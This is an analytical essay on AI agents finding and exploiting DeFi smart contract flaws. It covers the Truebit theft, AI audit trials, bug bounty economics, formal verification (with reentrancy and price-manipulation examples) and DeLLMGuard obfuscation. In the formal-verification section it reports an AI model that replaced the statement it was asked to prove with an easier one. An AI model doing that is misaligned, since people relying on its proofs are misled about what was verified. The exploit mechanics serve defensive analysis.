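The best candidates for AI-assisted theft are smaller attacks on contracts that people had stopped watching. In January 2026, an attacker took about $26 million from Truebit, whose contract was about five years old. Rekt News' *Truebit* reports that the same wallet had taken 5 ether from another project, Sparkle, twelve days earlier, and quotes a researcher as saying that old contracts were becoming more popular with attackers. Old code suits agents because a new model can cheaply search it for flaws that earlier reviewers missed.

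In June 2026, Chainalysis put losses from thefts involving unverified contracts, whose source code is unpublished, at $36.7 million, with Truebit accounting for about 70%. Until recently, a project could hope to deter thieves by not publishing its source code, because the blockchain then shows only machine code, which is slow for people to read. A decompiler turns machine code back into something closer to source code, and a language model can help interpret the result. Chainalysis expects more of these thefts as decompilers improve. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* quotes the firm's conclusion that Truebit's attacker was "methodically searching for vulnerabilities" in both verified and unverified contracts.

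However, a methodical search doesn't require AI, and the use of AI against Truebit is still only suspected. When Cheng and colleagues later tested a series of models on Truebit, only two could exploit it. This makes it less likely that an agent carried out the whole attack alone in January, although a skilled person could have used a weaker model to find the contract or read its code.

Stephen Ajayi, who leads audits of blockchain applications at the security firm Hacken, said in DL News' *Crypto hack with AI stand to make millions of dollars* that attackers were making identical attempts on many contracts at once and probing thousands of them within minutes. Other experts told DL News that they were convinced attackers were using AI at scale, but Ajayi said only that the attempts were consistent with "scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance". An ordinary script can send the same transaction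 to a thousand contracts. Signs that an attacker had adapted to each contract would be stronger evidence of AI, because a simple script can't do that.

More recent thefts have added little evidence that AI agents are involved. On 3 December, the writer Molly White recorded two attacks that used technical flaws. *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes how one attacker took about $2.23 million from Hydration, a DeFi blockchain, by forging a price update. Another took about $9.9 million through ApeChain, where a bug let the attacker double a balance 28 times in one transaction. An agent could plausibly find flaws like these, but White mentions no sign that one did.

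### Could something else explain the rise?

North Korea accounts for much of the money stolen but not for the number of attacks. It took about 59% of the crypto stolen in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures cited in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025), and TRM attributes 66% of the losses in the first half of 2026 to it. But TRM describes North Korea's best teams as running a few carefully targeted operations a year. Subtracting North Korea's share from TRM's totals shows that other thieves took about $600 million in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 they carried out far more attacks but took about $330 million, roughly half as much.

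More money in DeFi could also attract more thieves, and in earlier cycles it usually meant more successful attacks. But Chainalysis observed that losses from DeFi stayed low in 2025 even as the money held there recovered, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*.

TRM attributes the rise to there being more DeFi services, tokens and contracts to attack. This surely contributes, since old contracts stay on the chain while developers add new ones, but the number of targets would have had to grow very quickly to explain a 150% increase in attacks within a year. Better monitoring may explain some of the rest, because trackers used to miss small thefts.

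None of these explanations rules out AI. By late 2025, anyone could use a commercial model to scan a contract for about a dollar, and it would be surprising if no thief had done so. AI probably contributed to the increase in small contract exploits, but it is impossible to estimate how much from the public data.

### How do the public warnings hold up?

Mitchell Amador, Immunefi's chief executive, warns of a "vulnerability apocalypse" and says AI has greatly expanded what attackers can do. The record number of attacks partly supports the second claim. The losses do not yet look apocalyptic, since contract exploits took at most about $210 million in six months from a sector holding more than $100 billion. Immunefi's own half-year report found that the worst damage increasingly came from stolen keys and infrastructure failures, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion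 in H1 2026*. Amador's company sells protection against the threat, though this does not make his warning wrong.

Manuel Aráoz, the founder of OpenZeppelin, went further and called all of DeFi unsafe. The theft from Balancer is the best evidence for that view because Balancer's contracts had passed several audits. It supports the claim that no audit can guarantee a contract's safety, if that is what Aráoz meant. But 125 exploits among thousands of services, most of them small, are far too little evidence to predict that most DeFi services will soon lose their users' money.

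In *AI and the future of cybersecurity*, Eddy Lazzarin and Matt Gleason of a16z crypto argue that AI makes existing weaknesses easier to find and exploit but does not introduce entirely new ones. That fits the thefts described here, none of which depended on a flaw that only a machine could have created. Owners of old contracts still have reason to worry, because flaws that were too expensive to look for in 2021 may now cost little to find.

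Bankless' *AI Finds 70% of Smart Contract Exploits* (2026) is a podcast episode from 5 March with Alpin Yukseloglu of Paradigm, who helped build EVMbench. Its description presents the rise in exploit scores from about 12% to over 70% as a reason to rethink security, and describes a future in which criminal and honest hackers use AI against each other around the clock. The title overstates the result, because the 70% was a score for exploiting flaws, and agents did much worse at finding them.

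After the April thefts, Ryan Sean Adams, one of the podcast's hosts, posted "I think this is AI". According to StationLM's *The $280M DeFi Exploit That Changes Crypto Forever*, the guests on a later episode about one of those thefts focused on other problems. Dan Elitzer discussed failures in DeFi's architecture and the need for industry-wide security standards, and a speaker called Odysseus discussed weaknesses in the people around a system and ways to enforce safety rules while a contract is running. The known causes of the Drift and KelpDAO thefts fit the guests' emphasis better than Adams's guess.

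Even after the Binance theft, Roberts (2026) wrote in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* that AI would soon be "turbocharging" such crimes. For the largest thefts, that is still a prediction. AI may already have made a difference in small contract exploits, but evidence is scarcest there because few victims of a $219,000 theft can pay for a long investigation.

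## Can audits, bug bounties and formal verification keep pace?

AI agents can now do part of an auditor's job. To estimate how much, the audit firm Dedaub had a range of agents review code from eight audits that it had finished before it began using AI, without showing them the audit reports (Mansouri, *AI Smart Contract Audit*, November 2026). Each audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days. Together, the reports listed 61 bugs that the auditors had rated medium, high or critical, of which 32 (52%) were found by at least one agent.

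| Severity | Bugs in Dedaub's reports | Bugs that at least one agent also found |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |

The medium-severity bugs that the agents missed tended to involve accounting, business logic or the project's specification, where a reviewer has to know what the developers intended the code to do. These totals also combine the findings of all the agents. In the six audits of code written in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, the agents together found 73% of the serious bugs, but the typical agent found 45%.

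The agents also found 16 serious bugs that the auditors had missed, none of them critical. That brings the known total to 77, of which the auditors found 79% and the agents together found 62%. If the two groups' misses were independent, the overlap between their findings would imply about 92 serious bugs, including about 15 that neither group found. The true number is probably higher, because bugs that are easy for people to find are often easy for agents too.

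False alarms seem to be much less of a problem than in 2023, when only about one alarm in 24 was real. Of each agent's ten most severe findings per audit, an average of 4.5 matched the auditors' report and 1.1 were serious bugs the auditors had missed. The agents had rated the rest as minor. Mansouri's breakdown does not list false alarms separately, and people still had to review every finding rated medium or above.

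Mansouri concludes that AI cannot audit a contract on its own. A bounty hunter can look for any serious bug in any project, while an auditor has to find as many bugs as possible in one project. Dedaub sells audits, so this conclusion suits its business, but it also published the 16 bugs its own staff had missed. The trial compares people without AI to AI without people, so it doesn't test the combination of the two, which Dedaub now offers.

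AI can also help before auditors start reading the code. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the audit firm Trail of Bits prepared to review parts of the Miden virtual machine, which runs programs and produces cryptographic proofs that they ran correctly. Miden's developers had written its core library in a new low-level language with almost no tools for reading or checking it. Over six months, Trail of Bits had AI agents build a code viewer, a decompiler, an automatic bug finder and a mathematical model of the machine.

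These tools found several flaws, including a missing check that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal from account holders. Work on the mathematical model also produced 95 machine-checked proofs covering a large part of the core library. Claude built a working prototype of the code viewer within days, but the decompiler took months, and the team settled for one that handles only part of the language correctly. Trail of Bits had time for this because Miden's developers were still finishing the code, and few DeFi projects are likely to give their auditors six months' notice.

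### Should projects audit the same code again?

Dedaub ran its trial twice on the same code, in June 2026 and about four months later. The share of serious Solidity bugs that the typical agent found rose from 23% to 45%. Together, the agents found 13 of the 22 bugs in June and 16 in the second run. A project that scanned its code in June and fixed everything the agents reported would still have had at least three serious bugs that agents could find by the autumn.

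Attackers benefit from this progress without building anything. In the second run, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each given a single short prompt, beat the elaborate systems Dedaub had tested in June. The gap between plain models and purpose-built agents shrank only from 17 percentage points to 15, a change of less than half a bug in a sample of 22, although Mansouri says the gap is closing.

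Scanning 10,000 lines of code costs roughly $13 to $22 with a single prompt and about $756 with Dedaub's most expensive system. Running that system monthly on the same amount of code would cost about $9,000 a year in fees, compared with at least $70,000 for a traditional audit of a medium-sized project. The fees don't include the time people spend checking the findings.

This is good evidence for Zhou's advice to scan continuously. Audit firms would profit from repeated work, but the trial mainly supports running cheap AI scans each time a better model comes out. Paying people to repeat a full audit is most justified when the code or other contracts it relies on have changed.

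### How do bug bounties cope with AI-written reports?

A project with a bug bounty programme decides which contracts to cover and how much to pay for each type of bug. The platform that hosts the programme receives reports, checks whether they are valid, settles disputes and processes payments. Only the first valid report of a bug earns the reward. The platform can also close a report as "informative", which acknowledges it but pays nothing.

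AI has made bug reports much easier to write, but people still have to check them. In March 2026 the platform Bugcrowd said that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, according to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had ended their bug bounty in January after a flood of AI-generated reports. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that Code4rena, which runs contests for smart contract auditors, discourages reports written by language models because so many are invalid.

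Platforms have responded by making it harder to submit reports. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they earn their first reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam. Code4rena sets stricter limits for people with a poor record of valid reports.

These rules may drive away honest researchers without deterring attackers, who don't need to submit reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* works through an example in which ten attackers and about 26 expert bounty hunters race to find the same severe bugs. When new rules raise the cost of taking part by 36%, the number of hunters falls to about nine, but all ten attackers remain. If checking reports costs the project nothing, its expected costs rise by 9% because attackers win more of the races. But when checking is expensive enough, the savings from fewer reports outweigh the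 losses from extra thefts. The more a project could lose in a theft, the more expensive checking has to be for the rules to save money.

Each remaining hunter's chance of being first to a severe bug rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. But they are no better off, because the model assumes that people join until the expected payoff just covers the cost of taking part. A platform that looked only at each hunter's success rate could easily conclude that the rules were working.

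The example leaves out the worthless reports that the rules are meant to prevent, and if attackers are assumed to gain less, the same rules can help the project. A safer conclusion is that filtering out worthless reports is better than deterring everyone from reporting. AI could do some of the filtering, but honest researchers may give up if it often rejects genuine reports.

Requiring a working exploit is probably one of the less harmful bounty rules for smart contracts, because a bounty hunter can demonstrate a flaw safely on a forked chain, and agents like A1 do this anyway. In other kinds of software, the rule can force a researcher to choose between breaking into a live system and going unpaid. Suppose preparing a report costs $500 per real flaw. With one flaw in every 1,000 scans, this adds an average of $0.50 to the $3 cost of a scan and raises the hunter's break-even value from $60,000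 to $70,000.

### Buterin's case for defence by proof

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues that technology can give defenders a lasting advantage. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for "defensive acceleration", which means faster progress on technologies that make defence easier, as long as they don't hand more power to central authorities. He argues that decentralized and democratic societies do best when defence is easy, and that easy attacks lead to constant conflict and eventually to rule by the strongest. He thinks central control is risky because the people in charge can cause the harm. He also doubts that slowing technology down can work forever, because whoever cheats will get ahead.

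In *A shallow dive into formal verification*, Buterin (2026) applies this thinking to software. Formal verification means proving, in a form a computer can check, that code meets a written specification. The technique is almost 60 years old but has remained niche because the proofs are tedious to write. AI can now write them, and nobody has to trust it because a separate program checks every step. A person only has to read the statement that the AI proved.

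Buterin is responding to people who believe defenders will have to outspend attackers on AI. A proof could end that contest for the property it covers, because attackers can't make the code break a rule it has been proven to follow, however much they spend. He therefore sees AI's ability to find bugs as a serious but temporary problem. He expects software to divide into a small, heavily verified core, including Ethereum itself, and less reliable programs with few permissions.

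He thinks proofs work best where the goal is much simpler than the code. A contract for "wrapped ether" is a good example. Users deposit ether, the contract records a balance for each of them, and they can withdraw it later. *evm-smith* presents an AI-written version in 86 bytes of machine code, with a machine-checked proof that the contract stays solvent. In simplified form, if b₁ to bₙ are the users' recorded balances and E is the ether that the contract holds, solvency means that

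b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ E.

Both sides of the rule start at zero. A deposit of x adds x to both sides, and a withdrawal of x subtracts x from both. The contract refuses any withdrawal larger than the user's balance. Since no step can break the rule, no sequence of steps can break it. Testing can't give this assurance because, as Bankless points out, it covers only the cases someone tried.

The contract also has to update a user's balance before sending the ether. Suppose Anna has a balance of 3 ether and Ben has 7, and Anna withdraws 3. If Anna's account is itself a contract, receiving the ether can trigger its code, which can call the wrapped-ether contract again before the withdrawal has finished. If the wrapped-ether contract pays Anna before updating her balance, the recorded balances still total 10 ether during that second call, but the contract holds only 7, so Anna could withdraw the same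 3 again. If it updates her balance first, both figures are 7. The proof in *evm-smith* covers repeated calls of this kind.

### What can a proof miss?

Solvency alone wouldn't protect Ben. If a faulty contract let Anna withdraw Ben's 7 ether, both sides of the inequality would fall from 10 to 3 and the contract would still be solvent. The specification also needs a rule that only Ben can withdraw from Ben's balance. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that choosing what to prove and how to model the code has become the hardest part now that AI makes proofs easier to produce. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise, but Buterin also warns that people forget to specify important properties. One AI model he used replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one.

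Developers may also verify only part of a system. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, its system for proving that programs ran correctly. Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

Manipulated prices are a harder problem because the contract may do exactly what its specification requires. Suppose a lending contract provably never lends more than two-thirds of the reported value of a borrower's collateral. A thief who pushes the reported price of a $1 token up to $10 can deposit 150 tokens and borrow $1,000 without violating the proven limit. When the price returns to $1, the contract has $150 in collateral for a $1,000 loan.

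The same problem can arise whenever a contract depends on another system. Some tokens deduct a fee from each transfer, so a contract might credit a user with 100 tokens after receiving 98. A proof that assumed full delivery would not prevent the shortfall. Similarly, a proof that the bridge released money only with its verifier's approval would not have prevented the KelpDAO theft, because the thieves had compromised the verifier.

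Buterin thinks formal verification is good at checking interactions between components, because a computer can check a whole system that is too complex for a person to follow. That works when developers can model all the parts in advance. But DeFi contracts often interact with contracts that strangers write later, so a proof has to allow for any behaviour by those contracts or make assumptions about them that may be false.

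Proofs are also less useful for code that is already live. If a team tries to prove that an old contract is safe and finds a flaw, it still needs a way to fix the contract. Attackers can use the same method to look for flaws in public code.

### Fixing a live contract

If the developers built in an emergency stop, pausing the contract is usually the fastest response. An authorized person sends a transaction, and the contract rejects some or all requests until someone lifts the pause. This works best when an honest person discovers the flaw first, but it comes too late if a thief takes everything in a single transaction.

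An upgrade takes longer because people have to check the repair. AI can draft one quickly, but in tests many AI-written patches blocked legitimate users. Once the new code is live, anyone can compare it with the old version and look for the same flaw in other projects that copied it.

When neither remedy is available, honest hackers can attempt a "white-hat rescue", in which they use the flaw themselves to move the money somewhere safe and then return it to its owners. An AI agent can speed up a rescue about as much as a theft, because both need similar transactions. But rescuers still have to find the owners and decide whether they have the right to move other people's money. A thief may exploit the flaw first, as happened with the second flaw in Xiao and colleagues' search.

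Huang and colleagues contrast smart contracts with the Linux operating system, whose maintainers are identifiable and have an established process for security reports. A contract's owner may be anonymous and offer no way to report a flaw. Contracts without an active owner gain least from better AI because nobody scans them with new models, pays for reports or deploys repairs. Their users can protect themselves only if they hear about the danger and can withdraw.

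Giving owners more power to intervene is also risky because a thief who takes over that power can use it, as the Drift thieves did. Removing such powers would prevent this kind of theft but make flaws in the code permanent.

### Can developers make code harder for AI to scan?

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed DeLLMGuard, a system for publishing a contract's source code while making it harder for AI agents to analyse. An agent can usually find the source code at the address that users call. DeLLMGuard keeps the contract's own logic the same but publishes the code at a different address and places extra contracts in between, so the agent has to work out which code runs.

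Agents using GLM 5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to identify known flaws in 387 contracts. They fully identified the flaw in 23.5% of runs without the protection and 6.6% with it. For the 341 contracts that did not already use a proxy, the protection raised the cost per identified flaw from about $1.19 to $7.34. Explaining the method to the agents helped only a little. With the explanation, GPT-5.5 identified 32 of the 341 flaws instead of 12, compared with 96 when the contracts were unprotected. GLM 5.2 did slightly worse with the explanation than without it.

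Auditors need to read the code too. The project can give its own auditors a map of how the contracts fit together, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that independent researchers may have to do more work. Many bounty hunters are independent researchers. If the extra cost falls equally on attackers and bounty hunters, the tenfold gap between their break-even values remains. The project gains an advantage over attackers but may lose the help of honest outsiders.

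The defence may not last, because an attacker who builds a tool to trace the links between contracts can reuse it on every protected project. Huang and colleagues accept that future agents or tools may weaken the defence. It also can't protect old contracts that nobody can replace.
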